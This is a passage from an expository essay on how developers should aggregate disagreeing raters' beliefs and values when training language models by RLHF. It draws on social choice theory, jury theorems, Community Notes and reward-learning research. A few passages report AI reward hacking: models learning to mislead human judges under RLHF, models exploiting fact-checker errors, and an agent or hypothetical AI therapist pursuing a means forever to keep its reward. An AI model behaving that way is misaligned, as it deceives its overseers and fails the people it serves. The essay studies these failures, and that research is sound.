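The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can even be zero or negative unless the group adopts further conditions. A developer who accepts the theorem therefore still has to decide whose beliefs and whose values should count for more.

It also doesn't rule out every agreement that Mongin would call spurious. In another version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the first effect enough to accept the second, and the other wants the second enough to accept the first. Their beliefs are identical, so the restricted condition preserves their agreement, and any average of their utilities with positive weights will favour the bridge. Mongin thinks their agreement still gives an outsider no reason to support the bridge. This seems too strict for most preference data, because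 people routinely accept compromises for different reasons. A developer who rejected all such agreements would have very little data left to train on.

### Keeping up with new evidence

A group's beliefs should also change sensibly when it learns something. The standard method for one person is Bayes' rule, which drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a new version of the duel to show that ordinary averaging of beliefs conflicts with this rule.

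There are now three possible states. In state 1, man 1 is stronger and would win. In state 2, man 2 is stronger and would win. In state 3, the men are equally strong, but man 2 has a better weapon and would win. Man 1 has the same utilities as before. Man 2 is reckless and doesn't mind dying, so he values losing at 0 and winning at 1. The men then learn that man 2 does not have a better weapon, which rules out state 3.

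| | Utility if man 1 wins | Utility if man 2 wins | Probabilities before | Value of duel before | Probabilities after | Value of duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Man 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Group, ordinary average | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric average | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

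With ordinary averages, the group starts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. If it applies Bayes' rule to these averages, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 rise to 0.83 and 0.17, and the duel is worth 0.08. But if each man updates first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the probabilities are 0.72 and 0.28, and the duel is worth −0.19. With the same evidence, the group wants the duel if it averages before updating but not if it averages afterward.

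A geometric average avoids this conflict. For each state, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities and takes the square root. This gives √(0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.357 for state 1, √(0.05 × 0.15) ≈ 0.087 for state 2 and √(0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.265 for state 3. The group then divides the results by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. When it learns that state 3 is false, it gets 0.80 for state 1 and 0.20 for state 2, whether it updates before or after averaging.

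Dietrich proves that this is the only kind of rule that works in general, as long as there are at least three states and everyone considers some state possible. Suppose that a group always updates by Bayes' rule, that small changes in people's preferences don't make the group's preferences jump, and that it respects unanimous indifference when everyone holds the same beliefs about everything. Its values must then be a weighted sum of its members' values, as before, but its beliefs must be a weighted geometric average:

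P₀(s) ∝ Π_i P_i(s)^(v_i)

The symbol Π means the terms are multiplied together, ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to one, and the weights v_i are non-negative and add up to one.

Dietrich's condition on unanimity is even weaker than that of Gilboa and colleagues, because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. For example, two people may both be confident that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy, one because she believes that government advisers predicted harm and are honest, the other because he believes that the advisers predicted no harm and are wrong.

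The geometric average also has drawbacks. If anyone with a positive weight gives a state zero probability, the group must too, however likely everyone else thinks it is. The result can also depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. Dietrich acknowledges that ordinary averages do better here, at least if dividing the possibilities differently doesn't change people's own beliefs.

Neither average takes account of what people's beliefs are based on. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose a tenth are white, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Both then say there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, so either average is 10%. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%, so both must have drawn white balls, and the total is certainly even. Likewise, raters who have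 read different research on phones could know more together than any average of their opinions reflects.

### The phone panel in numbers

These rules give different results for the phone panel. In the original version, the raters value the regained learning at 10 and the lost freedom at 5.25 on average. A ban therefore has a positive score if the panel's probability that both phones harm learning and a ban would cut their use exceeds 0.525. The table assumes that weights are equal and that each rater treats the two claims as independent.

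| How the developer combines beliefs | Probability that both claims are true | Score of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Average each rater's probability that both are true | 0.495 | −0.30 |
| Average the beliefs about each claim, then multiply | 0.526 | 0.01 |
| Geometric average over the four combinations of true and false | 0.618 | 0.93 |
| Geometric average over "both true" and "not both true" | 0.492 | −0.33 |

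So combining beliefs and values separately does not guarantee that A will win, although A won when the developer counted votes on premises. It does show that the panel is close to evenly divided. The Bradley–Terry formula converts A's score of −0.30 into a 43% chance of being preferred, compared with 25% from the pooled choices.

Separate records are most useful when new evidence arrives. Suppose good trials show that phones harm learning and that bans cut phone use. A developer who has recorded beliefs and values separately can raise both probabilities to nearly 1, which brings the ban's score to about 10 − 5.25 = 4.75. If the trials instead show that phones are harmless, the score falls to −5.25. In either case, the developer doesn't need to ask the raters anything new. If the developer had recorded only the four choices, the label would stay at three to one for B until someone collected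 new choices, and the model would keep learning from beliefs that the trials had shown to be wrong.

### Overriding what everyone chose

Combining beliefs and values separately can lead to a result that every rater rejected. The three workers all voted against the safety device, so a manager who bought it because each premise had a majority would need a strong justification. In their 2007 paper *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List connect this objection to a "minimal liberal" view of politics, on which a group should decide only what to do and people's reasons should remain private. The opposing, deliberative view is that a group should be able to justify its decisions with reasons it has accepted as a group.

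Mongin replies by separating what people prefer from what they decide. If citizens unanimously elect a president, the result is legitimate even if some voted tactically and would have preferred someone else, because citizens have the right to decide. The Pareto principle concerns preferences, which don't carry that right. By this standard, an employee-owned company should probably respect a unanimous vote by its workers. Raters, however, report which response they think is better, usually without any promise that their choice will be final, and the model's answers will mostly affect other people.

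Gilboa and colleagues also say only that the men's agreement is not a good reason for society to approve of the duel. The objection is to a stronger claim, that the duel should not take place. Similarly, a developer who discovers a spurious agreement can treat it as weak evidence without training the model to do the opposite of what the raters chose. It would be better still to tell the raters why they agree and ask them to choose again. The raters who both favoured a strict ban might then want quite different advice.

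A more sceptical objection is that there may be no hidden beliefs to separate from values. We can't identify a person's beliefs from their choices without a further assumption. One reaction, which Dietrich describes, is to reject talk of hidden beliefs and respect every unanimous choice. This objection would be serious for a developer who had only raters' choices, but it is less serious if raters can also state probabilities or answer conditional questions. A developer who misjudged the raters' beliefs, though, could override a genuine agreement.

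### Who chooses the premises?

Whoever chooses the claims that raters judge can also influence the result. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank chair who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of its three members disagree. The chair instead asks the board to vote on two other claims: that the economy will grow, and that growth would make prices rise. Each claim gets a majority, and together they imply that prices will rise, which the board would have rejected in a direct vote.

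This could easily happen with the phone panel. If the developer asks about all three premises separately, the panel supports A. If the developer instead merges the first two into the single claim that a ban would improve learning, raters 1 and 2 reject that claim, raters 3 and 4 accept it, and the vote is tied. The averages have the same weakness. In the table of scores, the geometric average comes out for a ban when there are four possibilities and against it when there are two, even though the raters' beliefs are the same.

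The problem has no complete technical solution. Dietrich identifies two conditions central to resisting this kind of manipulation, and proves that for almost all sets of questions, only a dictatorship satisfies both. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) argues that a good rule should give the same result for equivalent questions, however they are phrased.

Raters can also manipulate the result. If rater 1 wants B to win and knows how the others will answer, they can tie the vote on whether a ban would cut phone use by falsely answering "no". Dietrich and List show that voting on premises is easier to manipulate than voting on conclusions. If people care only about the outcome, they will answer strategically, and both methods will produce the same verdict. Voting on premises is safe from manipulation only if people care about the group's reasons as well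 as its decision.

These are good reasons to be careful, but not to go back to collecting only choices. A developer who does that still decides which prompts and responses raters see. Collecting premises at least makes the framing visible, so outsiders can criticise it. A developer could settle the list of claims before seeing any choices, let people on both sides add to it, and test whether a few reasonable ways of dividing the question give the same answer. If the answers differ, as with the phone panel, reporting a clear verdict would be misleading.

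Separate questions can also make better use of what people know. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, prove that voting on premises combines information more efficiently than voting on outcomes in a group of any finite size whose members want the same thing. Raters want the same thing when their disagreement is factual or instrumental, but not when it is terminal. Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges choose between the two methods case by case, first discussing matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent, and then holding a "metavote".

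### Three roles for raters

So far the same four people have supplied both the beliefs and the values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a reason to use different people for each. Coyne argues that developers use raters in three roles, often without saying which, and that each role calls for a different way of collecting data. In the extension role, raters judge as the developer would. In the evidence role, they help the developer find out what is true. In the authority role, they have a right to settle the matter as representatives of the public, whether or not the developer agrees.

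| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the developer does | "Which best fits company policy?" | compare with the developer's own labels | usually one verdict |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant knowledge | whether a claim is true, given what they know | see whether raters agree | usually one verdict |
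| Evidence about a community's views | a representative sample, or people who know the community well | whether most people would find a response offensive | don't expect agreement | the share who hold each view |
| Authority | a random, representative sample | whether the system should be able to give a response | don't expect agreement | needs a moral argument, with majority vote as one starting point |

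Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model that helped establish RLHF, mainly in the extension role. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". This instruction doesn't make clear whether raters should follow company policy, public opinion or their own judgement. If raters interpret it differently, they will disagree even if they share all their beliefs and values.

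Mixing the roles can also defeat the purpose of collecting the data. The vendor for HelpSteer2 removed raters who disagreed with the majority, which a developer should not do if it wants raters to represent the public. This filter might catch factual mistakes, but on a question of ends it would remove people like rater 3 for having an unusual view. Coyne adds that a company that filters raters this way while claiming to follow the public may appear to have handed over responsibility that it has kept.

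The evidence role suits disagreements about facts and means, and the authority role suits disagreements about ends. To find out whether phones harm learning and whether bans work, a developer should ask people who know the research, since a random sample of the public has no special knowledge of it. To decide how much attainment matters compared with freedom, the developer should ask a representative sample of the public, because experts on phones have no special right to settle that question. A single panel that compares whole responses will usually be wrong for at least one of these questions.

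However, Coyne's roles don't exactly match the three kinds of disagreement. The extension role can cover any of them, because it depends on whose judgement the developer wants, not on what the question is about. Coyne recommends it mainly for style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk.

Raters can also play the evidence role on some questions about values. Whether a song lyric is offensive by a community's standards is a factual question, like the earlier one about whether most parents would dislike a phone ban. If moral questions have right answers, as some philosophers think, raters could provide evidence about those too. Raters 3 and 4 would then still have a terminal disagreement under the test, but to settle it a developer might look for people with good moral judgement rather than a representative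 sample.

Political controversies fit least well. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that who won is a factual question, but assigns the choice to the authority role because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The threefold scheme would divide the question further. Who won is a matter of fact, whether a refusal would calm people or make them more suspicious is a matter of means, and how to weigh public trust against candour is a matter of ends. Only the question of ends seems right for a representative panel. If the panel decided the other parts too, a majority could make a chatbot withhold a well-established fact because of a mistaken belief about what the refusal would achieve.

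Coyne recommends splitting rating tasks into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each, but leaves open how to weigh the results against one another. For beliefs and values, the developer can use the expected-utility formula to combine the experts' probabilities and the public's values into a single score for each response, but still has to decide how to weigh one person's values against another's.

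## How should disagreements about facts be settled for training?

The expected-utility formula requires a probability for each disputed claim, and a response's score can depend heavily on that probability. For a factual claim, the probability should be based on the evidence, not on how many raters believe the claim. Suppose 30% of a large group of raters think the Sieve of Eratosthenes solves an algebra problem. A model that reproduced their opinions in proportion would give a useless method to three users in ten, none of whom would want it if they knew it didn't work. People usually benefit from being overruled about algebra, unlike people overruled about ends, who lose something they care about.

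Raters' opinions still matter as evidence of what is true, which is the second of Coyne's three roles. A developer therefore has to decide how to get the most accurate answer from people who disagree.

### When a majority is likely to be right

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting on facts in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is then:

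P(majority right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. With five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the chances of three, four and five correct answers are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 84%.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
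|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

Adding raters helps only if each is right more than half the time. If most raters would give the same wrong answer, a larger panel is more likely to choose it.

The theorem also fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a misleading article dominates the search results for a fifth of claims, so that each rater has only a 30% chance of being right about them, compared with 80% for the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%. Even a majority of a thousand raters would be right only about 80% of the time, because it would nearly always be wrong about the misleading fifth.

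Real raters show a similar shortfall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, using online research. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Five raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90% if their errors were independent. Ties explain some of the gap, because the researchers counted tied sentences as inaccurate, but the raters probably also found the same sentences hard.

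### Giving some raters more weight

More accurate raters' votes should count for more. When raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p on a yes-or-no question is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The first rater should outvote two of the second kind, and will be right in 80% of such disputes if both answers were equally likely to begin with.

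Developers rarely know these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene's method estimates them without an answer key:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate how often each rater errs, treating those guesses as correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

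This works well when careless raters make scattered mistakes. But if most raters share a misconception, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the method gives less weight to anyone who knows better. A developer can reduce this risk by including some questions with known answers, preferably on the same subject, since a rater who is reliable about algebra may not be reliable about phones.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that aims to find the correct answer even when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than was predicted. For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose people are asked whether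 Philadelphia is the capital, and 65% say yes, but the average prediction is 75%. "No" gets 35% of the answers, more than the predicted 25%, so the method correctly selects "no". It works here because people who know the capital also know that others get it wrong. In the paper's tests, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

The method is less promising for political disputes, because people may misjudge what others think for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Suppose 40% of raters believe a claim and predict that 50% of people do, while the other 60% predict 20% because they don't know many people who believe it. The average prediction is 32%, which is below the actual 40%, so belief in the claim is surprisingly popular whether or not the claim is true.

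### Experts and sources

Hiring experts is a more direct way to raise accuracy, but developers should ask them to judge the disputed claim itself rather than choose the response they prefer. Besides MultiPref, Jha examined MT-Bench, a benchmark that both its creators and recruited experts had rated. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were judging whole responses, so differences in taste could explain some of these disagreements.

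An AI judge may be a poor substitute for experts in choosing between responses. All three AI judges that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed with the majority of crowdworkers more often than with the majority of experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. An earlier paper, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), found that human raters' scores matched domain experts' scores about 70% of the time, and AI raters' scores about 64%.

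AI does better when it can look up evidence for a specific claim. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, and judges each claim and then the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, a much higher share than the human majority did.

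Before asking raters for a preference, a developer could use a fact-checking system to check the claims in both responses, correct or flag the false ones, and show raters the result. Raters who would otherwise disagree only because one of them believed a false claim might then agree.

### Rewarding true answers

Another option is to build fact-checking into the reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction with documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise. This reduced the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in long answers by 39.3%. The trained model made nearly as many correct claims as before and kept its skills in mathematics, coding and following instructions. On short questions, it answered "I don't know" more often and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers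 on one test and 21.7% fewer on another.

Rewarding accuracy alone can make answers less useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe an early version of their model that was asked who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Their solution was to add a term for relevance:

reward = F / (T + 1) + 0.1 × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

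F is the number of claims that the sources support and T is the total number of claims. With only the first term, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a stronger AI judge preferred the new answers to the original model's 43.5% of the time. With both terms, the figures were 68.1% and 54.4%. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) addresses a related problem by building a checklist for each question of the information an answer should cover and using it as a reward.

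Both 2025 studies relied on AI systems to check claims, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that they had no human validation. A model trained on such checks might learn to exploit the checker's mistakes as well as to tell the truth.

Sources may also conflict, and research on phones and learning may well do so. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a flat "yes" and a flat "no" would each contradict some document, so in principle the model should learn to describe the disagreement. But a single inaccurate web page could also make a true answer lose the reward. For an open question, the developer could instead ask several experts for probabilities, take the ordinary or geometric average, and reward answers that express a level of confidence close to that average.

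### Can people still check a strong model's answers?

Ordinary raters are becoming less useful as judges of fact. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval made answers more convincing but barely more correct, and that people made more errors when judging them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with the model GPT-5-mini on the same questions, on subjects from science to spotting deception. The majority answer from people was right on 49.9% of questions and the model's on 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The participants answered the questions themselves, and grading a model's answers may be easier. But GPT-5-mini was a small model from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so people could probably correct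 them less often.

People can still help if a developer can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. In the study of Gemini's sentences, the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less on 280 of the 1,918. The human majority was right on 71.3% of these and the fact-checker on 60.5%, so it made sense to let people decide them.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
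| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Showing people search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well produced no clear improvement, because they followed the AI when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy on hard questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly where one of those answers was right.

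These benefits may not last. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, they were individually 82.7% accurate without help across all the sentences. The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing its reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. More careful human raters supplied the study's correct answers, so the percentages measure agreement with their judgement.

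To settle disagreements about facts, a developer should probably rely mainly on automated checks against sources and save human effort for claims where those checks are uncertain. This doesn't apply to values because, as Jain and colleagues point out, people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences.

### Agreement across political camps

On political topics, raters may distrust both the experts and the sources. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. An early version, then called Birdwatch, published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). The system switched to its present approach, called bridging, in March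 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Meta's *Community Notes* similarly requires people who have disagreed in the past to agree that a note is helpful.

X's algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The term μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm learns from past ratings alone. Their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and publication depends mainly on it.

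Suppose 80% of raters are on the left (f_u = 1) and 20% are on the right (f_u = −1), with μ = 0.5 and i_u = 0 for every rater.

| | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | All raters | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 100% | 20% | 84% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Note 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

The old rule would publish only note 1, because most raters share its viewpoint. Bridging ranks note 2 higher.

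Agreement between camps with different biases is some evidence of truth, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Their judgments are closer to being independent, as Condorcet's theorem assumes. But both camps may believe the same myth, and one camp may reject something true. Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes their algorithm selected appealed to people with different politics and made readers less likely to agree with the posts' potentially misleading claims. This shows that the notes were persuasive, but it is only indirect evidence that they were correct.

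The algorithm seems better at avoiding false notes than at publishing true ones. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites early research suggesting that published notes tend to be accurate in at least some domains. It also cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that found 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear.

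Divisions other than politics can also keep a note from appearing. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second scale, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been unhelpful, but an accurate note about vaccines will also go unpublished if people who distrust health agencies reject it.

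A developer could use bridging to find wording that both sides accept, or to decide which claims to check first, but shouldn't treat a lack of agreement as evidence that a claim is false or unsettled. Bridging also doesn't give more weight to better-informed raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that X's algorithm, after adjusting for ideology, gives all raters equal influence over a note's estimated quality, and proposes a version that doesn't.

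### Truthfulness and political lean

Training a model on facts can also change how it scores political opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher rewards on average.

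The researchers had removed the little openly political content they found in the training data. They also tested whether a simple model that used only short sequences of words would show the same lean, which would suggest that writing style was responsible. Style could explain the lean in one dataset but not in the other three, and the cause remained unclear. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

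These models were small, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones. The finding still matters because a reward for truth is supposed to apply only to facts. Whether unions deserve more power depends partly on what people want, and a science dataset can't settle that. If training on facts raises the reward for one side's answer, it influences a dispute about ends without anyone having debated those ends.

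Forcing a reward model to score both sides equally would be a poor remedy, because some political statements contain false factual claims. A developer could instead apply the truth reward only to claims that someone has checked, then test the model on pairs of statements that differ in values but make no disputed factual claim. If the model consistently favored one side on those pairs, that would be a reason to change the training.

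### When dissent is worth keeping

Even on a question with a right answer, a developer can lose information by discarding the minority's view. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, criticise the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. They give four reasons to value it for the sake of knowledge:

- People with different backgrounds bring different skills and information, so they are less likely to make the same errors.
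- Members of marginalised groups who have worked together to understand and resist their treatment may notice things that others miss, such as a coded insult.
- People who expect to be challenged look for better evidence and examine the other side's more closely.
- Disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason to be less confident.

One of their examples is an evaluator who sees that a response creates a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. A majority vote would treat her as an outlier, and so would most methods of weighting raters if she often noticed things that others missed.

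Fazelpour and Fleisher expect disagreement to be most valuable when a task is complex or uncertain, or needs knowledge that comes from particular experience. They expect it to help less with routine tasks, and they don't think every minority view deserves to be kept. They also warn against assuming that anyone from a marginalised group has the relevant insight, and suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups who are more likely to have it.

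Their main practical advice is to collect people's reasons and let people respond to one another, since discussion can correct mistaken judgements, while voting only counts them. They criticise both bridging and majority voting for looking for agreement in people's judgements without letting them argue. The evaluator's reason would persuade anyone who checked the other datasets, while trying the sieve would show that the case for using it was wrong. A developer can therefore keep a dissenting view on record as something to investigate, without training the model to present it as equally likely to be true.

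### Who decides that a dispute is factual?

All these methods give someone the power to overrule raters, so it matters who decides which disputes are factual. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide tasks into three classes. In the first, such as counting words, the answer is directly observable and disagreement is an error to remove. In the second, such as saying what an unclear image shows, guidelines help but reasonable people may still differ. In the third, such as identifying sexist language, people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll would preserve disagreement in the second and third classes.

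This scheme preserves disagreements about values, but the claim that phones harm learning doesn't fit well in any of its classes. The claim is either true or false, but nobody can observe which directly, and raters will draw on their own experience to judge it. If a developer puts it in the first class, raters who doubt it will be treated as careless. If the developer puts it in the third, the model may treat a research question as a matter of personal outlook.

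Definitions can also make a value dispute look factual. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers sought and got high agreement among the people doing the sorting, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* alongside the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, a developer could define a "harmful" school policy as one that lowers test scores. Raters would soon agree about which policies were harmful, and rater 3's concern for pupils' freedom would count as a failure to follow the guidelines. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that wants clean data has a reason to prefer definitions that produce agreement.

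The developer could make this harder by writing down, when it draws up its list of factual claims, what evidence would show each one to be false. If nobody can say what evidence would count against a claim, the developer shouldn't treat disagreement with it as an error.

Correcting the belief and leaving the choice to the rater also helps. Suppose good evidence shows that phones harm learning. The developer can then stop rewarding responses that deny it, but still has to ask rater 1 again which response is better. A rater who cares enough about pupils' freedom would still choose B. If many raters accept a correction and still don't change their choices, the dispute was probably not about facts.

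## What should training do with disagreements about means?

Raters 2 and 4 disagree only about what a ban would do, so correcting beliefs about phones won't settle their dispute. The usual training method doesn't settle it either, because it rewards whichever means raters choose as though they wanted that means for its own sake.

### How a means gets a reward of its own

A learner can confuse the reward of a state, which is what a person gets from being in it, with its value, which also includes what the person can expect to follow. If Alice dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health, a plate of them has a low reward but a high value. Marklund and colleagues define conflation as learning a blend of the two:

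c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V

Here r̂ is the learned reward, r is the true reward, and V is the value if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on, measured relative to the long-run average reward. The constants c (which must be positive) and k rescale and shift the learned reward without changing which behaviour earns most. β, which earlier stood for the strength of training, is now the degree of conflation. It is close to 0 if the learner has mixed in a little value, and 1 if it has mistaken value for reward altogether.

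Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that even a little conflation of means and ends can be disastrous, though it might seem harmless or even useful because it rewards an agent for making progress.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains | remains |
| Means | −1 | reaches the goal | remains |
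| Goal | M | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

Suppose ε is 1/15 and M is 20. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. In general, its average reward per step is ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε). An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

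Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 2 instead of −1. Staying at the means then earns 2 per step, while always moving earns 22 every 17 steps, or about 1.29 per step. The agent therefore stays, and the person gets the worst possible result. With these values of ε and M, a degree of conflation of about 13% is enough to cause this. If ε is 1/1,000 and M is 1,000, about 0.2% is enough.

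Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems:

1. However small the degree of conflation, if it stays above some fixed minimum, the agent in this example will stay at the means whenever M is large enough and ε small enough.
2. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge each by its reward plus what they expect to follow, while the learner assumes that they judge only by reward. If the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.
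3. In the three-state example, a reward learned in this way from someone with correct beliefs produces the worst policy whenever M is above a modest threshold, which is about 1.08 when ε is 1/15.

The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state example. The second applies more widely, but only to comparisons of single steps. With longer trajectories, the learner recovers some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe problems in other environments where the agent can't often return to the states with high reward but can easily return to some state with high value and a reward well below average. They haven't proved this, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation.

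There is some evidence from video games that an agent trained on a learned reward can pursue a means without going on to the end. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but one such agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value these short exercises might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

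A chatbot that writes a single reply can't get stuck in a loop like this. The problem there is that the reward model gives high scores to whatever raters expect to work.

### Rewarding the most popular means

Even a rater whose beliefs are all correct can cause conflation, and raters with conflicting beliefs add a further problem. Suppose 100 raters care only about exam results. Seventy think a phone ban would do more than a homework club, and score it 2 higher. The other 30 score the club 2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each rater picks their favourite about 88% of the time, so the ban wins 65% of the pooled choices and gets a reward about 0.63 higher. If a trial then showed that the club works and the ban doesn't, all 100 raters would want the club. The reward model would still give the ban a higher reward, because its training data reflected the most common belief among the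 raters.

The means most people prefer may be little more helpful than one chosen at random. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each of 300 questions, participants picked which of two plans they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then followed one of the two, chosen at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Six reward models did about as well, at 51% to 60%.

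People often couldn't have spotted the problem by reading the plans. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Most people preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two simpler searches, got the right answer.

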